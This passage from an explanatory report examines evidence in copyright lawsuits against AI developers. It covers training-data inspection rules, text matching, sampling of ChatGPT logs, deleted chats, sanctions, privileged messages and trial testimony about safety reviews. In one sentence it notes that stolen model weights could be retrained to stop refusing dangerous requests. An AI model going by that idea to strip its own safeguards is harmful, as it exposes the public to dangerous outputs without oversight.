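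In the newspapers' case, training data is classed as attorneys'-eyes-only. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025) lets each party name up to five in-house lawyers to see such material, none of whom may have a role in which they could use it for business or editorial decisions. The Times's reporters therefore can't write stories from what its lawyers find in OpenAI's data.

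Under the order in the authors' lawsuit, lawyers who hire an expert must also investigate whether that person has worked for the developer, or has worked or consulted for a direct competitor. The order defines a competitor as any company that develops AI to sell or offer to the public. Such a history doesn't automatically exclude an expert, but the lawyers must disclose it along with the expert's name, and the developer then has ten days to ask the court to block access. Most people who know how companies build the most capable models have worked at one of those companies, so a developer can contest many of the experts a plaintiff most needs.

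Source code has further restrictions. Experts read it on an offline computer, may not copy any lines into their notes, and may print no more than 50 consecutive pages.

Some judges now also restrict which AI tools parties may use with discovery material. OpenAI's protocol with the newspapers has no rule about AI tools, but the experts could install only software that OpenAI approved, so they probably could not have sent the data to a chatbot. Documents given to the other side are easier to upload. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026) describes two orders from March 2026, neither in a case against an AI developer. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, the court barred the parties from uploading any document produced in discovery to a public AI tool, partly because nobody may be able to retrieve the document once a company has trained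 on it. In *Morgan v. V2X*, the court allowed confidential material only in tools whose providers agree not to train on it, to limit its disclosure to others, and to delete it on request.

The *Morgan* court recognized that poorer litigants may not be able to afford such tools, which could be a serious handicap in a suit against an AI developer. METR's researchers needed GPT-5.6 Sol to get through about 1,300 transcripts, and a training dataset is far larger. But a plaintiff who pasted OpenAI's source code into Claude would be sending it to a competitor.

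In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a lawsuit by visual artists over the image generator Stable Diffusion, the only part of the protective order still in dispute was the definition of source code. The artists wanted to limit it to a program's human-readable instructions, while the companies wanted it to include comments, revision histories, formulas and engineering specifications. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California chose the companies' definition in its *Order on ESI Protocol; Protective Order; Deposition Protocol* (2025), reasoning that a description of code may be as sensitive as the code itself. The order's strictest tier of protection can therefore cover a design document that contains no code.

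The *Andersen* order also left the two sides to negotiate how the companies would produce data about the models. The artists had proposed direct access to databases if the parties couldn't agree on a format, and the companies objected that this could open up their computer systems without the artists having to show a need. The court told both sides to work out a protocol for databases too. In *Tremblay*, the plaintiff authors already had a room, a computer and a set of rules by the corresponding stage.

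### The lost search results

The newspapers began inspecting OpenAI's data in October 2024. OpenAI had given them two virtual machines, simulated computers that run on larger ones, to search several hundred terabytes of text. In a joint letter to the judge on 1 November, The New York Times, Daily News and OpenAI gave conflicting accounts of how the inspection was going.

The newspapers reported missing software, searches that OpenAI had shut down, and nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. Their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days on the inspection and found millions of the newspapers' works, but did not know how many more there were. OpenAI replied that the experts had overloaded the file system with badly formed searches, and that other plaintiffs' inspections had gone smoothly. It said it had installed hundreds of software tools at the newspapers' request, but that they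 had also asked for some that were irrelevant or did not exist.

The newspapers and OpenAI also disagreed about who should search the training data. The newspapers wanted OpenAI to admit which of their works it had used to train each family of models from GPT-1 to GPT-4o. OpenAI said this amounted to almost 500 million separate requests for admission, covering nearly 20 million works. It said it could not easily identify the newspapers' content, and that the rules allowed it to offer an inspection instead.

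On 14 November, the newspapers lost all the programs and search results stored on one of the two machines. In a letter to the judge, quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*, they blamed "OpenAI engineers". According to Karpan's *NYT To OpenAI* (2024), they called the erasure accidental and said they had lost a week's worth of search results. Cen and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed the newspapers' handling of the system. Nobody could restore the original folder structure and file names, so the remaining results were no longer reliable evidence of where OpenAI had used the articles. By then the newspapers had spent more than 150 hours gathering the evidence.

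The newspapers argued that the loss showed why OpenAI should search its own data. OpenAI later agreed to do more of the work if the newspapers narrowed their requests. The newspapers now supply web addresses and six-word sequences from their articles, and OpenAI searches its training data for them.

On 9 July 2026, the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organizations asked the court to penalize OpenAI. After questioning an OpenAI employee under oath, they alleged that the company had misrepresented its ability to search its training data and output logs for two years. If they are right, OpenAI could have spared them much of the inspection. But the public version of the testimony is largely redacted, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) reprints an article from the Times, a party to the case. OpenAI did not immediately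 respond to the Times's request for comment.

### Matching by web address and six-word sequences

If a dataset records each page's web address, a search for "nytimes.com" finds the pages that OpenAI collected from the New York Times website. The search misses articles that another site republished and any that OpenAI stored without their addresses.

Six-word matching uses the text instead. A program takes every run of six consecutive words in an article and searches for it in the training data. Suppose a newspaper published the sentence "The mayor sold the old harbor to her brother for one dollar." Its twelve words contain seven such runs, from "the mayor sold the old harbor" to "to her brother for one dollar". The table shows what the program would find in three invented passages.

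| Passage in the training data | Longest run of words in common | Matching six-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| "Last spring the mayor sold the old harbor to her brother, records show." | 9 | 4 |
| "The mayor sold the old port to her brother for one buck." | 5 | 0 |
| "Her brother paid the mayor one dollar for the disused port." | 2 | 0 |

Changing "harbor" to "port" and "dollar" to "buck" is enough to hide an obvious copy of the sentence from the program. In a full article, someone who changes a few words will usually leave some longer runs of words intact, so the program should still find the copy. It can miss a thorough paraphrase entirely. Such a miss may matter less in a copyright case than it seems, because copyright protects an author's expression and not the facts.

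Common phrases can produce false matches here, as they can in extraction. A single six-word match proves little, because it could be a phrase like "at the end of the day", but hundreds of overlapping matches in one document leave hardly any doubt. Matching three words instead of six would catch more reworded copies but also produce far more coincidences.

### What each material can prove

Training data is the most direct evidence that a developer had a text. It may also show how many copies the developer had and which site or collection each came from, which extraction can't show. Sterne Kessler cites *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, in which the court could see copied work in the training data and ruled in February 2025, without a trial, that Ross had infringed. Failing to find a text in the data is less conclusive. OpenAI offered the newspapers the data it could locate "after a reasonable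 search" and reserved the right to add more, so a missing article may be in a dataset it hasn't produced.

A model may not have learned from every text in a dataset, because developers remove duplicates, low-quality pages and material on unwanted subjects before training. Source code shows how they do this. An expert might find that a program strips out copyright notices, or that a filter for abusive material skips one type of file. But code shows only what a program would do if run, so the expert also needs configuration files and records of the run to prove that a developer used a particular version and settings on a given model's data.

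An expert who has a copy of the weights can repeat a test on the same version of the model, even after the developer updates its service. The other side's expert can check the result on an identical copy. Experts can also turn off the random choice of words, so that a prompt produces nearly the same reply every time.

The weights also provide exact probabilities, which many closed services hide. Suppose a model gives each word of a 50-word passage a 90% chance of following the words before it. The chance of producing the whole passage is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A tester with an ordinary account would need about 200 attempts on average to produce the passage once, and the developer might then dismiss the result as contrived. An expert with the weights could calculate this probability in one run. If each word had a 50% chance instead, the chance of producing the whole passage would be about one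 in a quadrillion, so 0.5% would be strong evidence that the model had memorized it.

Finally, an expert who has the weights can record the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt, alter some of them, and see how the reply changes. The expert can also run the model with and without its system prompt to find out whether a dangerous answer came from the model itself or from the system prompt.

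However, training combines tiny adjustments from trillions of words, and the weights do not record which text caused which adjustment. Even if a model reproduces a passage or assigns it a high probability, that doesn't show where the developer got the text. Reproducing what a user saw requires the system prompt and filters from that day as well as the weights.

If a judge has the developer run the saved version instead of handing over the weights, the developer could still report the probabilities, but the plaintiff would need a way to check that the developer ran the right version.

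### Why access may not be enough

Computing power limits inspection. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 25 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Searching training data is slow. At one gigabyte per second, a program would need about three and a half days to read 300 terabytes once. The plaintiffs in *Tremblay* canceled a search for one book in one dataset because it would have taken more than six hours.

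Sterne Kessler suggests that the developer calculate a hash, a short code derived from the text, for every work in a dataset, so that the plaintiff can compare these codes with those of its own works. This is fast and reveals little of the dataset, but changing one comma produces a different hash, so the method misses nearly identical copies. An index that supports searches for short sequences would be fairer to plaintiffs. EleutherAI and OpenMined have demonstrated a way for outside evaluators to query a private training dataset without access to sensitive data.

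Experts need suitable tools and enough time to use them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025) provided for the programming language Python and four packages for analyzing data and text. The plaintiffs could ask for more software but had to supply it at their own expense. Sound recordings require different tools. The AI music company Udio let record labels search its training data with Audible Magic, a program that identifies songs.

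Without documentation, experts may not know what to look for. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the plaintiffs discovered databases of Meta's internal approvals for training data only because a document they had received contained a link. Cen and colleagues report that the court ordered a further search in November 2025. Old versions may also have disappeared. The newspapers wanted the index behind Microsoft's search engine Bing, but constant updates had overwritten the version they needed.

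Experts may not be free to talk about what they find. Under the New York authors' order, they may use protected material only for that lawsuit and must return or destroy it within 60 days of the case ending. The duty of secrecy continues until the developer or a court lifts it, and anyone who willfully breaks it risks punishment for contempt. An expert who came across a dangerous flaw while looking for copied novels could not simply publish it. Lawyers in another case could subpoena the material, but the developer would be notified and could object. The flaw might also become public through a court filing or a trial.

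### The developers' case for strict terms

Developers have good reasons for some of these restrictions. Sterne Kessler says gathering and preparing training data can cost up to tens of millions of dollars, and a competitor that learned what a developer had selected could avoid much of that expense. An expert who inspects the data and later joins a competitor can't forget what it contained. Training data can also include personal information about people uninvolved in the lawsuit.

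Theft of the weights would be much worse. A thief could run the model without having paid to train it and without the developer's filters or monitoring, and could train it further to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer couldn't cut off the thief's access the way it can close a customer's account. OpenAI says it blocks outgoing connections from its research systems unless it has specifically approved them. Many law firms and consultants would struggle to match that security, and each additional copy gives attackers another target.

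OpenAI made a similar argument in *Tremblay*, objecting that the complete GPT-4 dataset would end up on a less secure system. Debevoise reports that the court ordered production anyway and told the parties to file an updated security protocol under seal.

The risk of theft justifies a locked room, an offline computer and limits on copying, but not an unreliable computer or a refusal to install harmless search software. It also doesn't justify permanent silence about every safety problem, since an expert could often describe a flaw to a regulator without revealing any code, data or weights.

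## What do user conversation logs prove, and how many are enough?

Training data shows what a developer copied, but the replies that ordinary users received are recorded in output logs. OpenAI holds tens of billions of these logs for ChatGPT.

A single log can prove that ChatGPT gave a particular reply to a real user, but showing how often that happens takes either the full set of logs or a fair sample.

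### The deleted chats

The New York Times and other news organizations suing OpenAI asked for logs in the spring of 2024. In January 2025 they complained to Magistrate Judge Ona Wang that the company was still deleting conversations. Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the chats that users had deleted. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

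OpenAI objected that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, so the few it had destroyed could not matter much. Wang recorded this argument in an order three days later, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025). The argument assumes that the deleted chats resembled the others, and District Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the litigation, thought they might not. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein upheld the order on 26 June and called it a "permissible inference" that some users want to delete chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The court lifted the blanket duty to preserve chats that autumn.

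### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times initially demanded 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. In July the news organizations asked the court for 120 million. According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, which it called "surely more than enough". The plaintiffs accepted but reserved the right to ask for more.

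In October, OpenAI changed its position and proposed to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample on 7 November and refused to reconsider on 2 December. Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes the finding that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". That standard is deferential, so another judge could reasonably weigh the competing interests differently.

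OpenAI had argued that conversations unconnected with the plaintiffs' works were irrelevant. But without them, no one can calculate what share of all conversations involve those works. They also bear on OpenAI's main defense, fair use, which allows some unlicensed copying and depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original. If many people get their daily news from ChatGPT, newspapers may lose readers even when no reply quotes an article, whereas evidence that hardly anyone does would help OpenAI.

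A search for the plaintiffs' works would also miss some reworded copies, as a search of training data can. Data Privacy and Security Insider points out that when one side controls the search tool and the matching rules, the other side may be unable to check whether the results are complete. If they had the whole sample, the plaintiffs' experts could choose their own definition of a match.

### The privacy objection

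The people in the logs have nothing to do with the lawsuit, and many of them told ChatGPT things they would not want a stranger to read. In its appeal to Stein, OpenAI (2025) argued that disclosure on such a scale was disproportionate. The news organizations (News Plaintiffs, 2025) dismissed the concern as a pretext.

Wang accepted that users' privacy interests were "sincere" but thought the safeguards sufficient. The sample was a tiny part of what OpenAI held, the company would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the sample could be used. OpenAI relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 decision about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein replied that those callers had not known they were being recorded, whereas ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. Stein also found no authority requiring a judge to order the least burdensome discovery possible.

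Shrinking the sample protects only the users whose conversations are left out. Removing names does little for a user who describes a rare illness and a small town, because those details can identify them. Users also chose to share their conversations with OpenAI, not with a newspaper's lawyers. The protective order protects users better because it restricts those lawyers whatever the conversations contain. OpenAI says it also set up access controls to stop the Times from copying or printing conversations that aren't directly relevant.

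OpenAI's privacy measures then nearly made the sample useless as evidence. The News Plaintiffs (2026) say in their motion for sanctions that the version OpenAI delivered on 15 December 2025 had more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. An AI tool had applied them. Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering facts.

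### Logs from before the filter

On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The order covers "the reservoirs of 78 million and 10 million logs", as quoted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). The plaintiffs often refer to 78 million, which is the larger of the two sets.

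OpenAI had collected these conversations for Project Giraffe, an internal effort to measure and block the reproduction of copyrighted text. According to the News Plaintiffs, the larger set existed by June 2023, six months before the Times sued, and OpenAI had already removed personal details from it. OpenAI had resisted producing the older logs, arguing that it would be a massive burden. In May 2026 it said the larger set had been available to the plaintiffs since April 2025, on the machine they used to inspect training data.

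Bloomberg Law reports that the logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. They can show how often the model reproduced articles for real users without the filter. Logs from after the change show how often copied text still reached users, which matters if OpenAI wants to prove that its safeguards work. A low rate after the change doesn't show that the articles are no longer stored in the model's weights, because a filter blocks output without changing the weights.

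Comparing the two periods gives only a rough measure of the filter's effect, because OpenAI also replaced its models over time and users who kept getting refusals may have stopped asking. The older sets also contain no conversations in which ChatGPT fetched pages from the web, so nobody can use them to test the claim that it copies articles it has just looked up.

### How much a random sample can rule out

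A random sample of 20 million conversations is about 0.1% of the roughly 20 billion that OpenAI holds. When the sample is such a small part of the whole, the precision of an estimate depends on the number of conversations sampled and how common the event is, and hardly at all on the fraction sampled. If 0.01% of the 20 million are relevant, the experts have 2,000 conversations to study, and the true rate is probably within about 4% of their estimate.

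Far fewer conversations would be enough to measure common uses of ChatGPT. If about 1% of all conversations were requests for news, a random sample of 38,000 would measure that share to within a tenth of a percentage point. Larger samples are needed to measure rare events.

Suppose the experts find no cases in n random conversations. If the true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives pn = 3.0, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Any higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time.

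| Random sample with no cases found | 95% upper limit on the rate | Cases still possible in 20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 million |
| 5 million | 0.00006% | 12,000 |
| 20 million | 0.000015% | 3,000 |
| 120 million | 0.0000025% | 500 |

The plaintiffs' original request would thus have lowered the limit sixfold. It would also have cost more, because computing and engineering costs rise with each additional record, according to OpenAI. Whether the extra precision is worth the money depends on how serious the harm is. Three thousand copied paragraphs might not affect a newspaper's revenue, but 3,000 conversations encouraging suicide would be very serious.

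A sample is a poor way to find a particular person's conversations, such as those of the attacker in the 2026 Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. If 20 million conversations were drawn from 20 billion, each would have a one in 1,000 chance of being included. An investigator in such a case needs a search by account. A publisher that wants damages for each article ChatGPT reproduced also can't get a complete list of those articles from a sample.

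Anthropic also offered sampled conversations to the music publishers suing it over song lyrics in *Concord v. Anthropic*. In a letter to Wang, OpenAI (2025) said that Anthropic had volunteered 5 million prompt-reply pairs without filtering them for relevance. The parties disputed sample size in that case too, and an expert declaration that Anthropic filed on the subject became notorious for a faulty citation. But OpenAI noted that the judge, Susan van Keulen, never had to decide whether a developer must hand over unfiltered logs.

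OpenAI was right that Anthropic's choice did not bind it, but the offer showed that a developer could produce millions of unfiltered exchanges. The units also differ. A ChatGPT log holds a whole conversation, which may include many prompts and replies, so 20 million logs reveal more than four times as much about the model and its users as 5 million prompt-and-reply pairs.

### What the experts found in the logs

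OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on 4 September, reports that the company's expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying from the news plaintiffs' works in the 20 million logs, a rate of 0.00012%. If the sample was fair, that implies about 24,000 cases in 20 billion conversations, with a 95% range of roughly 15,000 to 36,000. MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026) quotes a figure of at most 0.00007% for the authors' parallel lawsuits.

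OpenAI says the plaintiffs' experts found similar or lower rates. It gives a rate of 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News, which would be 22 conversations in 20 million. The rate it gives for The Intercept, 0.000002%, would be less than half a conversation, so The Intercept's expert must have used a larger set of logs or a different unit, and a court would need to know which to compare the rates.

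The result also depends on what counts as copying. OpenAI's expert counted only verbatim passages, so a close paraphrase of a whole article would not count. The longest passages reported from any of the analyses were 29 and 43 words. The denominator matters too. If only 1% of the conversations concerned news, the same 24 cases would be 0.012% of those, a hundred times the published rate, though still rare.

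OpenAI's expert also asked its models about 710 of the plaintiffs' works, chosen at random, and found no copying in more than 68,000 replies. If the replies were independent, the rule of three would put the copying rate for such prompts below about 0.004%. They are not independent, because a model that has not memorized an article won't reproduce it however often someone asks. If the right sample size is closer to 710 works than to 68,000 replies, the upper limit is about 0.42% of works. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers now assert 10.8 million works, and 0.42% of those is about 46,000.

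All of this supports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT rarely recited the plaintiffs' articles to users in the conversations the experts examined. It does not rule out that summaries and web searches harm the newspapers.

### When logs are missing or altered

The rule of three applies only to the set of conversations that was sampled. Anderson Kill, a law firm, notes that the 20 million logs run from December 2022 to November 2024 and exclude deleted chats, temporary chats and business customers' chats on ChatGPT Enterprise. The logs can't support any claim about models that OpenAI released after November 2024.

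Deletion weakens the evidence most if users delete the relevant conversations. Suppose OpenAI kept 20 billion chats and deleted another 10 billion. Finding no copied passages in a sample of 20 million surviving chats would suggest that at most about 3,000 of the surviving chats contain one. But if one in 100,000 of the deleted chats contained a copied passage, there would be another 100,000 cases that no sample of the surviving chats could reveal.

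*News orgs win fight to access 20m ChatGPT logs* reports that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI destroyed about a third of all user conversations in the month after the Times sued. They argue that people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall are especially likely to delete the evidence. This is plausible, but people also delete chats about their health, jobs and relationships. OpenAI keeps deleted chats for 30 days, so experts could compare a sample of them with chats that users kept. The court ordered a sampling exercise on the lost logs, for which OpenAI searched its 30-day records, but the results are blacked out in the public version of the News Plaintiffs' motion.

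The plaintiffs also complain that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of logs, which made them unsearchable. Compression is much less serious than deletion. An OpenAI engineer estimated the cost of retrieving and decompressing a sample, so the company evidently could recover such logs.

The sample differs slightly from the one the two sides agreed on. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". They put the total at 10% of the sample, although their figures add up to nearly 9%. They object that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web. Replacing logs would do no harm if both the missing logs and their replacements were random.

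If the missing 1.73 million logs had contained copied passages at ten times the rate OpenAI's expert found, the count would rise from 24 to about 43, and the rate from 0.00012% to about 0.0002%. Correcting for the substitutions alone would make verbatim copying look common only if the missing logs had a far higher rate than that. The substitutions could matter more for web searches, where the disputed replies may be more frequent and the plaintiffs have few other logs to check.

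Redactions cause a different error, in which a relevant conversation is in the sample but the expert can't recognize it. The plaintiffs say the less redacted version still hides some of their names and web domains. If a search detects only half of the real cases and finds none, the upper limit on their rate is 6/n instead of 3/n. OpenAI's expert would face the same problem, so the count of 24 may be too low.

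No such formula exists for sets of logs assembled for another purpose. OpenAI described the Project Giraffe logs as non-representative. A copied article in one of them proves that ChatGPT gave that reply, but the number of copies per million conversations may depend more on how OpenAI picked the logs than on how ChatGPT behaves.

### Penalties for lost evidence

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic information it had a duty to preserve. The other side must show that the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep the information and that further discovery cannot restore or replace it. If the loss prejudiced the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the prejudice, such as barring the party from relying on data derived from the damaged records.

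An adverse inference requires the judge to find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Even gross carelessness is not enough. If the judge finds intent, they may presume that the lost information was unfavorable to that party, or instruct the jury that it may or must do so. In the most serious cases, the judge can end the lawsuit in the opponent's favor. The federal appeals court that covers New York held in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025) that the opponent only has to prove intent by the ordinary civil standard.

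That will be difficult for deletions that users requested, because OpenAI can point to privacy as an innocent reason. The plaintiffs have a better argument about logs that they say OpenAI deleted after the order of 13 May 2025. If a party disobeys a discovery order, Rule 37(b) lets the judge punish it by barring evidence or treating disputed facts as established, without proof that it intended to destroy evidence.

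Wang put off a decision on sanctions in March 2026. In their July motion, the plaintiffs asked the court to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million logs for any purpose, but to let the plaintiffs use them to show how ChatGPT works. These requests can be consistent, because even a skewed sample can prove that something happened. The plaintiffs also want their legal fees and a finding, binding on the jury, that the full logs show "substantial and systematic" reproduction of their work.

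OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the accusations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In its formal response of 14 August, OpenAI argued that the plaintiffs had mischaracterized events and were objecting to routine discovery practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the sanctions motion. In early November, Rijo reported that both sides were also still waiting for a summary judgment decision.

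Barring OpenAI from using the sample, as requested, would fit the alleged harm fairly well, because the company would lose the benefit of a rate calculated from incomplete records. The requested finding goes much further. If the experts' rates are similar to those OpenAI reports, the surviving logs don't show systematic verbatim copying, and nobody can examine the deleted logs. A judge could still impose the finding as a penalty, but it would not be a measurement of ChatGPT's output to users.

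## What do internal documents and testimony add, and what becomes public?

An opponent needs OpenAI's own messages and records, or sworn testimony from people who worked there, to show what its staff knew or decided, because conversation logs don't record this.

### Pirated books at Meta and Anthropic

The writers suing Meta in *Kadrey* already knew from Meta's research paper that the company had trained the first Llama model on Books3. Discovery gave them much more, including evidence that Meta's engineers had discussed using torrents to download books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a huge pirate library. People who download files by torrent usually also share them with others. In filings that became public in early 2025, one engineer is quoted as writing in April 2023 that torrenting from a "corporate laptop doesn't feel right", followed by a smiling emoji. A later memo recorded that, after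 "escalation to MZ" (Mark Zuckerberg), Meta's AI team had approval to use LibGen.

No test of Llama could have shown that Meta's staff had doubts, or how far up the company the question went.

Informal messages are easy to read too much into, though. The engineer with the laptop may have been worried about copyright or about trouble with the IT department, and the emoji doesn't clarify which. Five months later, the same engineer wrote in an email that sharing the files with outsiders "could be legally not OK", which is much clearer evidence of a legal concern.

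Despite the messages, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in June 2025 that Meta's training on the authors' books was fair use, mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence that it harmed the market for their work. A separate claim about sharing pirated books through torrents survived.

Download records mattered more in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, at least five million of them from LibGen. He quoted chief executive Dario Amodei on the "legal/practice/business slog" the company had wanted to avoid. Alsup held that training on books was fair use but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not, so the surviving claim depended on where Anthropic got its files.

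Alsup also found that Anthropic had kept pirated books after deciding not to train on them, so having a dataset doesn't prove that a company trained on it. Similarly, a safety plan for a new filter shows what staff intended, but an opponent also needs release records or tests to show that the filter was running when a user got a harmful answer.

### Why did OpenAI delete its book datasets?

In 2022, before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI deleted two book datasets that it had made largely from LibGen. The authors suing it in New York want to know why. OpenAI first said it deleted the datasets because it had stopped using them. It later argued that all its reasons, including that one, were protected by attorney-client privilege.

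Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so OpenAI couldn't hide the deletion by discussing it with a lawyer. A lawyer's presence in a conversation also doesn't make every message privileged. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang read messages from an internal channel that OpenAI staff had first named "excise-libgen" and then, at a lawyer's suggestion, "project-clear". She found that in most of them, nobody was asking for or giving legal advice.

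In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over most of those messages, along with its in-house lawyers' communications about the deletion. She reasoned that a company can't give a reason for its conduct and then call that reason privileged. OpenAI had also denied infringing copyright willfully, which made its beliefs at the time relevant. OpenAI said it would appeal.

Messages showing that staff thought the datasets were illegal would help the authors prove that the infringement was willful. Willful infringement raises the maximum damages under US law from $30,000 to $150,000 for each work.

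OpenAI's position is defensible. A company that asks its lawyers about a doubtful dataset and deletes it on their advice has behaved sensibly, and may be less willing to ask again if that advice ends up in court. But a developer could also send its most embarrassing safety reviews through its legal department to try to keep them secret. Wang read the messages herself, which is a reasonable way to tell the two cases apart, though few judges could do that for millions of documents.

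### The president's journal

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its charitable purpose by becoming a for-profit business. In discovery, his lawyers obtained entries from the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In November 2017, Brockman had written that he and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B-corp is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.)

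Musk's lawyers presented this as Brockman worrying about how to conceal his plans. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) says instead that Musk had asked the two men to commit to the nonprofit, and that they refused because they might not be able to keep the promise. This explanation fits the sentence about a lie fairly well, but it is less convincing for a later line in the same entry, where Brockman predicted that Musk would "correctly" say they hadn't been honest with him.

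Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was deciding only whether Musk had enough evidence for a trial, and she did not choose between these readings. She wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive, in a passage reproduced by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff as claiming that her ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of "knowingly false assurances", a description that newspaper readers could easily mistake for the judge's own.

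The filing also quoted Musk misleadingly. It said he had insisted that OpenAI remain an "essentially" philanthropic endeavor. In the notes of the call, he was asking how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor", possibly an ordinary corporation. Leaving out the words about a transition nearly reversed his meaning. But OpenAI also chose which passages to publish, and marked a cut in the longest one, so readers still can't tell what both sides left out.

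The journal has since become evidence in other lawsuits. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to give parts of it to the newspapers and authors suing over copyright. Bloomberg Law described the order as short, with a fuller explanation to follow. Musk's lawsuit had made the journal's existence widely known, which made it easier for others to request.

### What the Musk trial put on the record about safety

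The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", ABC News reported. Safety still came up as evidence of whether OpenAI had kept to its mission and whether its chief executive, Sam Altman, was trustworthy.

The most specific testimony came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reports her testimony that a new model was due to go before an internal safety board and that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared it to skip the board. Asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, Murati said no.

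Much of the other testimony about safety comes from the eighth day of the trial, which Piedmont Exedra covered. The table separates sworn accounts from a lawyer's claim and from an expert's opinion based on that claim.

| Person | What they said | Kind of statement | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Altman wrongly said lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board | Sworn testimony | She now runs a competing AI company |
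| Rosie Campbell, former safety employee | OpenAI broke up two teams working on long-term safety | Sworn testimony | This doesn't show how safe its models were |
| Tasha McCauley, former director | The board doubted that it could trust what Altman told it | Sworn testimony | She had voted to fire him |
| Shivon Zilis, former director | The board was extremely concerned that it had not been told about ChatGPT's release | Sworn testimony | She works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him |
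| Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer | Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely said it needed none | Lawyer's claim | A lawyer's claims are not evidence |
| David Schizer, expert on nonprofits | A board should not accept such conduct, even if the model proved safe | Expert opinion | He assumed Molo's facts, and had earned at least $300,000 from the case |

Molo's claim probably concerns the same episode as Murati's testimony, but it goes further, since a company can skip one internal board's review and still run other safety tests on a model. Murati's account is evidence that Altman misled a senior colleague about a safety procedure. To find out whether the model was dangerous, someone would have to see its test results or test that version.

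Murati's interest in a competing company is a reason to treat her testimony with care, but not all of it was hostile. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*, a Reuters story, reports that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023. Witnesses on the other side had interests too. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

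Press reports of testimony can also be wrong. The Standard reports that Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos", while Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she said it of Musk. She probably meant Altman, since Reuters also quotes her complaint that "Sam" told different people opposite things. The remark should be checked against the transcript before anyone relies on it.

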